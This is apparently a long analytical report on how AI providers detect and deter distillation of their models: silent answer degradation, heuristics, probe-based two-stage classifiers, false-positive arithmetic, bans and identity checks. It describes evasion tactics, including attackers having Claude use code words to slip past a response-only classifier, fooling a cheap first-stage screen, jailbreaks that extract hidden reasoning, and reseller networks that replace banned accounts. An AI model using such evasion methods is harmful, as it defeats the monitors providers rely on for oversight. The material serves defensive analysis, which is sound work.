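The argument for altering answers silently is that extractors will work around a defence they notice. A banned extractor, for example, knows at once to open another account. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers gave up on the Fable model because they could see its safeguards at work. If the answers had seemed normal, they might have trained on bad data and discovered the problem only after paying for the training run. The possibility of silent alteration would also force extractors to check everything they collect.

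Altering responses can also protect the grades a model gives, which hiding its reasoning can't do. In the warfarin example, suppose the provider swapped the grade of the complete answer with that of the answer that explains the bleeding in jargon but gives no practical advice. Training on those grades would push the student model towards jargon and away from practical advice.

But it is unclear how well mild alteration would work. If reinforcement learning can repair a student trained on mildly poisoned traces, it may also repair one trained on slightly weaker answers. Stronger alteration would do more lasting damage, but an extractor could detect it by including some questions with known answers. It would also do more harm to any customer the provider wrongly suspected.

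The insurer with its 50,000 claims letters sends thousands of similar prompts, so a detector could easily mistake it for an extractor. Suppose the provider silently moves it to a weaker model, and the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 10%. The insurer then trains its own model on 3,500 more wrong labels. It would have complained the same day if the provider had closed its account, but because it doesn't know about the switch, it keeps paying full price and has no reason to appeal.

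Safety evaluators face a more serious version of this problem. They send many similar prompts, try to make models reveal hidden reasoning, and often test dangerous skills. If a provider silently weakens the answers, an evaluator may conclude that a model can't help with a cyberattack, even though the version other customers use can do so. A government or another company might then rely on that finding.

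Research on extraction would also suffer. If the providers had quietly given Javaheri and colleagues worse answers, their student models would have learned less, and the researchers might have concluded that summaries protect a model's reasoning.

Providers have publicly described narrower measures than the advisory recommends. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation without worsening the service for legitimate customers, but it did not explain how they would work. Its API silently drops encrypted reasoning that belongs to another account, which can make the answer worse, but the rule is published, so an honest developer can find out what happened. Neither the statement nor the API's behavior is an admission that Anthropic gives suspected extractors worse answers.

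Hartman and colleagues mention a gentler alternative that another group proposed in 2026. The provider makes the same random choices when different accounts send similar prompts. Each answer is as good as before, but an extractor with thousands of accounts should get less variety. A wrongly suspected customer would lose little or nothing.

A provider that prefers to weaken its answers could limit the harm by stating in its terms that it may do so, telling affected customers after a fixed period, and refunding those it wrongly suspected. It could also exempt safety evaluators who register their accounts, but registered evaluators could no longer be sure of getting the same answers as ordinary customers.

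## Detecting extraction with heuristics and classifiers

Before a provider can weaken the answers an extractor receives or close its accounts, it has to distinguish the extractor from honest customers. It can look at a single request, everything one account sends, or the combined traffic of accounts that seem to belong together.

A single request is occasionally enough to detect extraction. In the July campaign against OpenAI, operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, which ordinary software has little need to do. Each user sent only about four requests during the spike, so a per-account volume limit would have caught almost nobody.

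Most extraction requests look like ordinary work. Anthropic has published an example, approximating prompts it saw repeatedly, in which the user tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". A retailer studying its sales could send the same prompt. According to Anthropic, the pattern becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

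Suppose 400 accounts each send 50 variations, for a total of 20,000. Fifty data questions from one account wouldn't look odd. Together, though, the prompts might cover most of what a data analyst does, and the answers would make a decent training set. The retailer has no use for such a collection because it only wants to know about its own sales.

The provider can see this only after linking the 400 accounts to each other. Anthropic said in February that, alongside its classifiers, it had built tools to spot coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

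Evidence that depends on a large volume of prompts also takes time to build up. By the time 20,000 similar prompts have arrived, the extractor may have answers to all of them. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still generated over 13 million exchanges.

### The signals

Heuristics work best for signals that a provider can detect by counting or matching. For example, a provider can check whether two accounts share a payment card by comparing the card numbers, and it can explain the result to a customer who complains. The provider needs a classifier when the signal depends on what a text means.

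| Signal | Where it appears | Suitable detector | Honest customer who shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt templates | Account or group | Heuristic for near-copies, classifier for rewordings | A business whose software fills in a form |
| Narrow coverage of one skill | Account or group | Classifier | A company with one product |
| Requests for reasoning | Single request | Heuristic for stock phrases, classifier for the rest | A student who wants worked solutions |
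| Ranking and grading | Account or group | Classifier | A manager scoring support staff's replies |
| Maximum use from the first day | Account | Heuristic | A firm moving a finished product from another provider |
| Shared payment details | Group | Heuristic | Several teams in one company |
| Synchronised timing | Group | Heuristic for simultaneous starts, classifier for looser patterns | Offices that run jobs overnight |

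A simple rule for detecting templated prompts counts the three-word sequences that two prompts share and divides by the number that appear in either. Anthropic's example has 35 words, which gives 33 sequences. Changing "data analyst" to "financial analyst" alters three of them, so the two versions share 30 of 36 sequences and have a similarity of 0.83. A rule that links prompts above 0.8 would still link them. A thorough rewording would leave almost no sequences in common, and the provider would need a classifier that can recognise the same task in different words.

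A list of phrases would miss some requests for reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum describes eliciting and critiquing a model's chain of thought as prime targets for extractors. A request to write out the reasoning behind a finished response, like those Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, does not have to mention Claude's hidden reasoning.

Grading is even harder to detect, because a single request to mark an answer looks innocent. A classifier run on many requests together might detect that the answers come in sets of four or eight to the same question, as in the warfarin example, and that the questions cover dozens of unrelated subjects. A manager checking support staff would usually submit one reply per customer, all about the same company's products.

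Providers can use simpler rules for new accounts. A developer building a product typically sends a few test requests, fixes some mistakes and lets traffic grow with the number of users. An extractor may start with a finished script and expect to lose the account, so it has reason to use its full allowance immediately. To detect this pattern, the provider needs to know only the account's age and how much of its allowance it has used.

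Timing and payment details helped Anthropic link DeepSeek's accounts, which sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was spreading the load across the accounts to work faster and avoid detection. If so, the coordination hid the total volume from anyone looking at a single account, but it also made the accounts easier to link.

The joint advisory of 8 September lists similar signs, including fraudulent account creation, disguised origins and abnormal usage, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a summary for water utilities. The agencies matched the extractors' tactics to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but several weren't in it. A provider that wrote its detection rules from the catalogue alone could have missed those tactics.

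### A cheap screen and a costlier model

Running a classifier as large as the model it guards on every conversation would roughly double the computing bill. A two-stage classifier avoids most of this expense by checking every conversation with a screen that needs little compute and passing only the suspicious ones to a larger model. This design tolerates fairly frequent false alarms from the screen, because they lead to a closer look instead of a refusal.

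Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are extraction. The first screen might send 950 of those to the larger model, along with 5% of the 999,000 ordinary requests, or 49,950. The larger model then processes about 51,000 requests instead of a million. If it correctly flags 900 of the 950 extraction requests and wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary ones it receives, the whole system catches 90% of the extraction and flags 0.1% of all ordinary requests.

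Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a formula for the cost:

C = C₁ + f · C₂

The average cost of checking a request is C₁ + fC₂, where C₁ is the cost of running the screen, C₂ is the cost of running the larger classifier, and f is the fraction of harmless requests that the screen passes on to it. The formula leaves out harmful requests, on the assumption that they are a negligible part of real traffic. If the screen costs 0.1% as much to run as the model it protects, the larger classifier costs as much as that model, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running the model.

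Of their screens, probes take the least compute. As a language model processes each token, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these by learned weights and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This adds almost no compute because the model has already calculated the activations.

Averaging over a long prompt can hide one suspicious sentence, so Cunningham and colleagues also tried a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. Each new average is half the latest token's score plus half the previous average, and the probe's output is the highest value this average reaches. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens where two neighbouring tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the plain average is about 0.10, while the running average peaks at 0.70. The same problem would arise in detecting extraction when a request for hidden reasoning takes up one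 line of a long document.

With this probe as the screen, the cost fell more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. (The costs are illustrative, since the real ones depend on details of the models that Anthropic keeps secret.)

All of this work is about dangerous requests, such as questions about biological weapons, not extraction. The same is true of the best published figures from live traffic, which come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from a set of written rules, the "constitution" in their name.

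| | First version | Two-stage version |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |

Anthropic measured the 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In this version, a probe screens every exchange, and a combination of probes and a separate classifier makes the final decision. The separate classifier reads the request and the response together, because attackers had learned to have Claude use code words that looked harmless to a classifier that read only the response.

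These figures show that a provider can afford to screen all its traffic. They are weaker evidence of how accurate an extraction detector would be. A request for help with a nerve agent is dangerous whoever sends it, but whether a request to repair some code counts as extraction depends on whether the sender means to train a rival model on the answer.

### When most of the flags are wrong

The hypothetical detector above catches 90% of extraction requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million requests, it raises 900 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 47% of its flags are right. This happens because ordinary requests outnumber extraction requests by 999 to 1, and even a tiny error rate across that many requests produces many false alarms.

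In general, the share of flags that are right is

b · c / [ b · c + (1 − b) · w ]

where b is the share of requests that are extraction, c is the share of extraction that the detector catches, and w is its false-positive rate. The table keeps c at 90% and w at 0.1%, and shows what happens to a million requests as extraction becomes more common.

| Share that is extraction | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
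|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

A provider can make its flags more reliable by focusing detection where extraction is common, such as among new API accounts. If extraction made up 1 in 100 requests from new accounts and 1 in 10,000 from established customers, the same flag would be far more likely to be correct on a new account.

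Further evidence also makes flags more reliable. In the middle row, the odds that a flagged request is extraction are 900 to 999. If shared payment details were 20 times as common among extractors as among honest customers, finding them would raise the odds to 18,000 to 999, and about 95% of flags with this evidence would be right.

This calculation works only if the signals are independent, meaning that an honest customer who shows one is no more likely than other honest customers to show another. Repeated templates, narrow coverage and high volume aren't independent. The insurer with its 50,000 claims letters shows all three for the same reason, so counting them as separate evidence would make it look far more suspicious than it should.

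Counting flags over a whole account also helps. Under the same assumptions, an honest customer who sends 10,000 requests collects about 10 flags, while an account that sends as many only for extraction collects about 9,000. A provider that acted on every flag would eventually penalize nearly every large customer, but waiting until 1% of an account's requests were flagged would spare most of them. However, false flags tend to cluster. If a detector mistakes one of the insurer's letters for extraction, it will probably make the same mistake with thousands of others, because they share a template. If all customers send the same number of requests, a false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean that each loses one request in a thousand, or that one customer in a thousand can't use the service at all.

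### Anthropic's figure of 0.1%

In October, Anthropic said that its safety system had a false-positive rate of less than 0.1% for extraction and was "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons", according to The Straits Times. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* attributes the rate to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

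Neither newspaper mentions whether the rate counts requests, conversations or accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged customers for some requests that it blocks before answering, where its filters have an error rate below 0.1%. This suggests that the rate counts requests. The comparison with bioweapons also suggests this, because Anthropic measured the 0.05% for its Constitutional Classifiers per request. If the rate does count requests, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate ones.

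The false-positive rate could also mean the share of blocked requests that were legitimate. If that share were below 0.1%, the classifier would look much better, and customers would have less reason to object to the charge. In the example of a million requests, this would allow less than one false alarm for every 900 true ones, instead of 999. This reading is less likely because "false-positive rate" normally means the share of legitimate cases that a detector flags, but a customer who has paid for a blocked request would want to know which meaning Anthropic uses.

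Either way, the false-positive rate doesn't measure how much extraction the classifier catches, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero.

The classifier also has a narrow target. KultureGeek says it analyses requests that try, directly or indirectly, to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. These are the extraction requests most like dangerous ones, because their wording can reveal their purpose, so a low error rate is plausible. The figure shouldn't be applied to detecting graders, or extractors who collect ordinary answers about code. To detect them, Anthropic would have to rely more on patterns across accounts, and mistakes could be much more common.

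### Customers who look like extractors

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report on misuse in general, places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone", where a prompt could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as a request to translate text or modify code. The gray zone is particularly large for extraction, since extractors mostly want good answers to reasonable questions.

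Benchmark runs show many of the signals of extraction at once. A researcher who tests a model on the 30 AIME problems may run each one 64 times to average out the noise. That makes 1,920 contest maths requests in one template, sent as fast as a new account allows. The template may also ask the model to show its working. One difference is that the researcher repeats the same 30 problems, whereas an extractor wants new ones. A heuristic could therefore count distinct problems or check them against a list of public benchmarks. These checks would work less well for private benchmarks with thousands of questions.

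Enterprise batch jobs, such as the insurer's, are repetitive because the business is repetitive. Their content offers some evidence that they are legitimate, since real claims letters describe the uneven mix of accidents that an insurer receives. An extractor designing prompts would more likely cover the skill evenly, including rare cases. A classifier might learn to detect this difference, but it would not reveal what the insurer does with the labels afterwards.

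Academic studies pose a different problem, because a detector that flags them may be working correctly. Zhang and colleagues and the *s1* team queried commercial models to train student models on the outputs. Their requests differ only in purpose from the ones providers complain about.

A detector's false-positive rate depends on which requests the provider considers legitimate. If the provider treats academic distillation as a violation, it counts flags on academics as correct detections rather than mistakes, and its reported rate is lower. Two companies could therefore run the same detector on the same traffic and honestly report different rates.

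Extractors can also hide among ordinary customers. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated requests. If 5% of the 10,000 requests from one such account were extraction, the example detector would flag about 460 requests, mostly correctly, and the account would still stand out from an honest customer with 10 flagged requests. The more ordinary traffic a reseller adds, the smaller that difference becomes. A reseller with many real users doesn't need to generate this traffic itself.

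At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day per account. A modest business application could easily generate that many, so volume alone would not have distinguished those accounts from legitimate ones.

Extraction is hardest to detect when real people wrote the prompts, as with the requests from Kimi's customers that Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded to Claude. Those customers had no common template, asked about whatever they liked, and were presumably active at normal hours. Unless Moonshot added its own instructions, their prompts would help little with detection, so a provider would have to recognise the accounts from payment details, network addresses or timing. If an extractor buys transcripts from data vendors, as SenseTime allegedly did, there may be no extraction request to detect.

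### Extractors who adapt

A detector that catches extraction in last month's traffic may fail once extractors learn how it works. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a two-stage system, if an attacker can get the lightweight first screen to classify a request as harmless, the stronger model never receives it. They had not tested their classifiers against people trying to do this. The attack prompts in their data came from testers who were attacking other models and knew nothing about the probes.

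Anthropic later had testers attack its Constitutional Classifiers for more than 1,700 hours, in 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a single method that works on many dangerous questions). This is encouraging for two-stage systems, but the testers were looking for dangerous information, not training data.

An extractor can try each request from a different account and loses little if some fail. But it needs thousands of good answers, and disguising a request can make the answers worse. When Anthropic tested Claude on PhD-level science questions under various jailbreaks, the score fell from 74% to as low as 32%. That might be acceptable to someone who wants one dangerous answer, but an extractor copying Claude's scientific ability would be paying for much worse training data. Some jailbreaks did less damage, though, and Anthropic expects attackers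 to find others that preserve more of the model's ability.

The provider's task is also easier in one way, because a single leaked reasoning trace is almost worthless, whereas a single leaked recipe for a weapon could be a disaster. A detector that misses one extraction request in ten can still ruin a campaign if the provider uses its flags to find the accounts responsible. The provider can set the detector to flag only fairly clear cases, so fewer honest customers lose their answers.

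The public tests of extraction defences against adaptive attackers come from the providers. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had internal and external teams attack its filters, then corrected the weaknesses they found. OpenAI's automated test used six different attacker models that adapted to the system's responses, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI measured attempts to extract the model's reasoning about the current request as well as reasoning from an earlier one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate of attempts on current-request reasoning fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

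OpenAI tested all its defences together, so these results can't show how many attacks the classifiers stopped. They also cover only hidden reasoning, so they don't show whether an extractor who adapts could collect grades or ordinary answers unnoticed.

At a 0.9% success rate, an extractor would need about 111,000 attempts to collect 1,000 traces. If a classifier flagged even one in ten of the failures, the provider would have around 11,000 flags to use in linking the accounts. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic now does in some cases, also makes this probing expensive.

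Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods together have reduced the data that extractors harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times reports that this is measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if an extractor learned to avoid its detectors, that extraction would go uncounted and the reduction would look larger than it was.

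## Manual review, identity checks and account bans

Even with a good detector, the provider must decide how to respond to flagged requests. In the earlier example, the detector flagged about 460 of 10,000 requests from a reseller's account. The provider can block the flagged requests, limit the account's usage, ask for identity documents, close the account, or close every account that seems to belong to the same operator. Stronger measures hinder an extractor more, but they also do more harm to an innocent customer.

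### What a reviewer adds to a score

A human reviewer can read a sample of the requests that the detector didn't flag, look up the customer's business, check who pays the bill, and write to the customer with questions. In the insurer's case, the reviewer would find real claims letters, a company card, and a website older than the account. This evidence makes it much less likely that the insurer is training a rival model, but doesn't rule it out.

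An investigation can reveal that one account serves many people, as it did in a case from Anthropic's September report that involved biology, not extraction. Someone had used Claude to draft a grant application for poxvirus research. The account had been opened shortly before with a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through proxies that a banned "account farm" had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had written the grant application in about an hour. A single score for the account would have combined the activity of all these customers, and a ban would have cut them all off.

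In two other biology cases, Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on supported regions. Its biology classifier had let most of the work through, as designed. Reviewers who suspect extraction may be unable to prove that a customer is training a rival model, but they can likewise ban the account for giving a false location or reselling access, which is easier to prove. A provider's ban count can therefore include accounts that were never proven to be extracting capabilities.

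Reviewers can't look at every account. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Reviewers also have little to read when a customer's contract stops the provider from storing conversations. Anthropic lists abuse of these "zero data retention" arrangements among the ways that researchers tied to hostile states evade its controls.

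### Linking accounts and naming a company

A reviewer can save time by judging a group of accounts at once, provided they really belong together. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Each of these makes an account look as if it belongs to a separate household. To link the accounts, the provider has to rely on things that are harder to vary, such as when they start and stop or what requests they send.

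Linking the accounts identifies an operator, but the operator may only be a reseller. To name the company behind the requests, the provider needs evidence of who wrote them, such as code from an unreleased product or a known employee's login. Even then, an employee may be acting alone. OpenAI allowed for that in September when it named individuals associated with Moonshot rather than the company.

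A provider can close accounts without publicly naming who is responsible, but identifying them privately helps with bans. Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts to a specific organisation, instead of banning them individually, so that it can act against all of them.

Extraction continues while the provider investigates. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, one more day of watching would have let through nearly 3 million exchanges. But banning too early warns the operator while some of the accounts are still undiscovered. Anthropic says that when it banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

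### Blocks, caps, charges and bans

Blocking a single request leaves the account open and suits cases where the request itself is the problem, such as an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. A usage cap limits how much an account can use in a given period, regardless of what the requests contain. It slows an extractor who collects ordinary answers about code, but also an honest customer with a large project.

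A ban closes the account. Providers also ban "organisations", which can mean either billing records or real companies. In an API, an organisation is usually a billing record that covers several users and keys, and a reseller can replace it much as it replaces an account. When Anthropic acted against a network of fraudulent dating apps, it closed a "fleet of throwaway organizations" as well as the accounts of the operator's employees. Banning a real company, such as Alibaba, means closing everything the provider can attribute to it. Anthropic already refused to serve Alibaba, so a formal ban would help only if Anthropic could recognise the company's next accounts.

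When Anthropic described its latest measures in October, it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns, according to The Straits Times. Some of the bans came less than two hours after an operation began, according to KultureGeek. The Tribune reports that Anthropic also uses caps and charges for blocked queries against persistent abusers.

The number of bans is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts the extractors had left. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so tens of thousands of bans might mean closing two or three such networks, or the same one repeatedly. More bans could mean that Anthropic has become better at finding extractors, or that resellers are opening accounts faster.

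Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. Anthropic would not have kept all of this money, because some of the accounts used stolen cards and cardholders who notice the theft can get refunds. Still, a provider that loses revenue when it bans accounts has some reason to ban carefully, which counts slightly in Anthropic's favour.

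OpenAI and Google have described their responses in less detail. OpenAI said it "banned or restricted" fraudulent accounts after the July campaign, without distinguishing between the two measures. Google protects Gemini's reasoning in real time, which is closer to blocking requests than to banning accounts.

### Why bans leak

Resellers plan for bans. Anthropic calls their networks "hydra clusters" and says that when it bans one account, a new one takes its place. The networks spread traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single closure stops them. According to The Next Web, the joint advisory of 8 September calls the resellers' services "transfer stations" and describes operators whose systems automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one.

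Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. Anthropic's February post about the same campaigns gives no time. If the claim is right, a reseller that keeps each account for five days and needs, for example, three hours to replace it loses only about 2% of its working time. One that keeps each account for two hours would lose 60%, unless it had spare accounts ready.

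Spreading the traffic also defeats simple limits on volume. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges over about 24,000 accounts come to roughly 670 per account. The table gives the same calculation for other campaigns, using Anthropic's counts. (The Zhipu row covers only the exchanges that passed through its system for cleaning reasoning traces, and assumes that the 273 accounts Anthropic mentions carried all of them.)

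| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, before 23 February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 270 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |

Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six exchanges a day, which is less than many people use a chatbot. Zhipu's averaged about 280 a day. Any daily limit low enough to catch these accounts would also block a benchmark researcher who needs to send 1,920 requests.

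The average number of exchanges per account can hide large differences, however. In its February disclosure, Anthropic says Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, those accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while the other 23,000 or more accounts averaged at most about 570. A volume limit might then have caught many of Moonshot's accounts and missed most of the rest. The accounts may also have carried more traffic than these figures suggest, because resellers mix extraction with other customers' requests, and Anthropic may not have counted those requests.

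A usage limit works better when the provider applies it to a group of linked accounts. If the provider has linked 400 accounts through their payment details, it can give them one shared allowance, and the operator gains nothing by opening a 401st unless the provider fails to link it to the others.

### What a ban costs an extractor

An extractor who has to keep replacing accounts pays for them. If an account costs A dollars and makes n requests before the provider bans it, then

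account cost per request = A / n

The extractor also pays t dollars for the tokens in each request, so the total cost per request is A/n + t. Bans matter most when A/n is larger than t, which happens when n is below A/t.

The table uses an invented price of $10 per account. The lower price per answer, 1.73 cents, is the average that Zhang and colleagues paid for responses from GPT-5.4 mini. The higher price, 20 cents, is a guess at what a long coding task costs on a frontier model.

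| Requests before the ban | Account cost per request | Total with cheap answers | Total with dear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 cents | 1.8 cents | 20.1 cents |
| 670 | 1.5 cents | 3.2 cents | 21.5 cents |
| 67 | 14.9 cents | 16.7 cents | 34.9 cents |
| 10 | 100 cents | 101.7 cents | 120 cents |

For the expensive answers, the extractor spends more on tokens than on accounts unless each account is banned within about 50 requests. Cutting an account's life from 10,000 requests to 670 raises the extractor's total cost by only 7%, while cutting it from 670 to 67 raises it by 62%. For the cheap answers, accounts become the larger expense when each is banned within about 580 requests.

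The accounts were probably a minor expense in February. At $10 each, 24,000 accounts would have cost the three companies $240,000 in total. This supports Just Security's argument that private defences impose almost no cost on extractors.

Bans within two hours would change that. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account averaged about 36 exchanges an hour, so a ban after two hours would have stopped it at around 70, close to the table's third row. Capping new accounts at ten requests an hour would raise the attacker's cost further, since each account would make only 20 requests before the ban, at 50 cents each.

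But Anthropic's bans are only sometimes that fast, and a few long-lived accounts make up for many short ones. If an extractor buys two accounts, and one lasts 70 requests and the other 10,000, they cost an average of 0.2 cents per request, and the quick ban has achieved almost nothing. A provider gains more from finding accounts that have gone unnoticed for months than from catching obvious ones a little sooner.

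Extraction is also less expensive with stolen API keys, which Anthropic says resellers often use. The legitimate company that owns the key gets the bill for the tokens, so the thief's only expense is obtaining the key. Revoking the key quickly is the best defence.

Subscriptions have a similar effect, since a subscriber pays nothing extra for each message. According to Al-Sibai's *Anthropic Users Melt Down After Company Institutes New Rate Limits*, Anthropic's $200 monthly plan allowed up to 900 messages every five hours in July 2025. At that limit, a subscriber could send about 130,000 messages a month, at 0.15 cents each. If Anthropic had closed the account after one day, each message would have cost 4.6 cents. One subscriber used "tens of thousands" in model usage on a $200 plan. Anthropic responded with weekly caps for everyone and described the heaviest users as some of its "biggest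 fans" rather than as extractors.

Charging for blocked requests looks weaker on this model. According to Anthropic's September report, one company tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If each failure had cost 5 cents, the experiment would have cost about $600. An AI company can easily afford that, although an individual might not be able to. Losing accounts during the experiment would probably matter more to the company than the charge.

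An attacker may also run out of accounts before running out of money. At 67 requests each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have needed over 2 million accounts. Resellers would struggle to find that many at any fixed price, so A would rise as bans became faster.

### Identity checks and regional limits

Identity checks directly raise the price of an account, A. In the formula, raising A from $10 to $100 has the same effect as banning accounts ten times sooner. A customer who passes the check can keep working.

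Anthropic can ask customers for proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, but it doesn't check everyone. It bans accounts that fail to provide proof. An advantage for the provider over an immediate ban is that the suspected customer gets a chance to respond. However, a genuine document shows who opened the account, not who is using it now or what they do with the model's answers.

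In February, Anthropic had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to create fraudulent accounts. It didn't explain why they were exploited most, but it is probably partly because these programmes are meant for people who lack the usual signs of an established business, such as a company card or a trading history. If a programme offers free credit, extractors also spend less on tokens. The stricter checks will be hardest on the applicants the programmes most want to reach, such as security researchers who work alone.

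Regional restrictions let a provider close accounts without showing that anyone trained a model. Anthropic's restriction on China also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot allegedly used to forward its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so checking network addresses would not have exposed them. A rule based on ownership is even harder to enforce, because the provider has to find out who owns a company that may have been set up to hide its owner.

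Identity checks can also help a provider in court. LawAI thinks current law is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim over distillation, but that using false identities could support a civil or criminal claim. A forged document submitted to pass a check would be clearer evidence of deception than a pattern in a user's prompts.

### When the provider is wrong

A provider that bans 50,000 accounts and is right about 99% of them has still cut off 500 innocent customers. We can't use the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifier to calculate how many people the company has wrongly banned, because a ban may depend on more than the classifier.

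A blocked request leaves the insurer with one unsorted letter, but a ban stops its whole claims department until it can move to another provider. Banning linked accounts together can extend a mistake to more users. If one student in a university laboratory extracts data through an account paid for with the department's card, banning every account that shares the card would also remove innocent colleagues. When a thief uses a company's stolen API key, closing the company's account punishes the victim. Revoking the key would stop the thief and let the company continue with a new one.

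Charges for blocked requests do less damage, but KultureGeek points out that an innocent customer may find them hard to accept. At 5 cents per blocked request and an error rate of 0.1%, the insurer would pay an extra $2.50 for its 50,000 letters. If the classifier flagged the template that all the letters share, the insurer could pay $2,500 and get no letters.

The methods that reduce mistakes also intrude on privacy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that when Anthropic explained in February how it had identified the companies, one X user remarked that it seemed able to de-anonymise its customers with ease. Any online service with billing records can identify many of its customers, but matching request metadata to people's public profiles goes further, and so does reading their conversations.

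The people whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded have a stronger complaint. They believed they were using a Chinese model and had never agreed to Anthropic's terms, yet Anthropic learned enough from their requests to describe some of their work in its September report. Moonshot and DeepSeek exposed the data, if the accusation is true, but Anthropic chose which details to publish, and it left out individuals' names.

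Demanding a passport creates a different risk, because the provider then holds a document that links a real person to everything they have asked. A journalist or political dissident might reasonably refuse, and would lose the account just as an extractor would. Anthropic's main answer is that it asks only when it detects possible abuse. It also says that the fraud behind extraction harms legitimate customers, which is true of those whose keys or cards resellers have stolen. Neither answer helps the dissident, who may have triggered the check by using a proxy for safety.

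A fair appeal would reduce all of these harms. Anthropic's September report doesn't explain how a customer accused of distillation can contest a ban, how long a decision takes, or how often Anthropic reverses bans. A provider has some reason to be vague about its evidence, since an extractor could use the details to avoid detection. But it could still tell the insurer which rule it had allegedly broken, have someone who wasn't involved in the ban review the insurer's contracts and claims records, and restore the account with a low cap during the review. The cap would limit what the insurer could collect if it did turn out to be an extractor.

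## Whether one provider's defences are enough

Suppose Anthropic stopped every attempt to extract training data from Claude. A company that wanted the data could still go to OpenAI, Google or xAI. OpenAI made this point in its February 2026 letter to the House committee, predicting that adversaries "will simply default to the least protected provider". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

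1. Every provider's defences let some extraction through.
2. An extractor who meets strong defences can move to another provider, or reach the same model by another route.
3. What the extractor gets there is nearly as useful.
4. Therefore, a provider that strengthens its own defences mostly moves extraction elsewhere instead of stopping it.

A single weakly protected provider can undermine the defences of all the others, however good, if its model teaches a student nearly as much as the best model does. But if the best model teaches much more than the runner-up, its provider can hold extractors back considerably by itself.

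### The claimed fall of 90 to 99%

The best evidence that a provider can stop most extraction is Anthropic's claim on 12 October that extracted reasoning tokens had fallen by 90 to 99%. The range is wide, since a 90% fall lets through ten times as many tokens as a 99% fall.

Counting reasoning tokens makes sense, since most of the October measures protect reasoning. But if an extractor stopped collecting reasoning traces and had Claude grade its student model's answers instead, Anthropic's count would fall even though the extraction continued.

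A before-and-after comparison also depends on the baseline period, because extraction from Claude varied enormously during 2026. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and almost any later month would look quiet compared with that peak, even if the new defences had done little.

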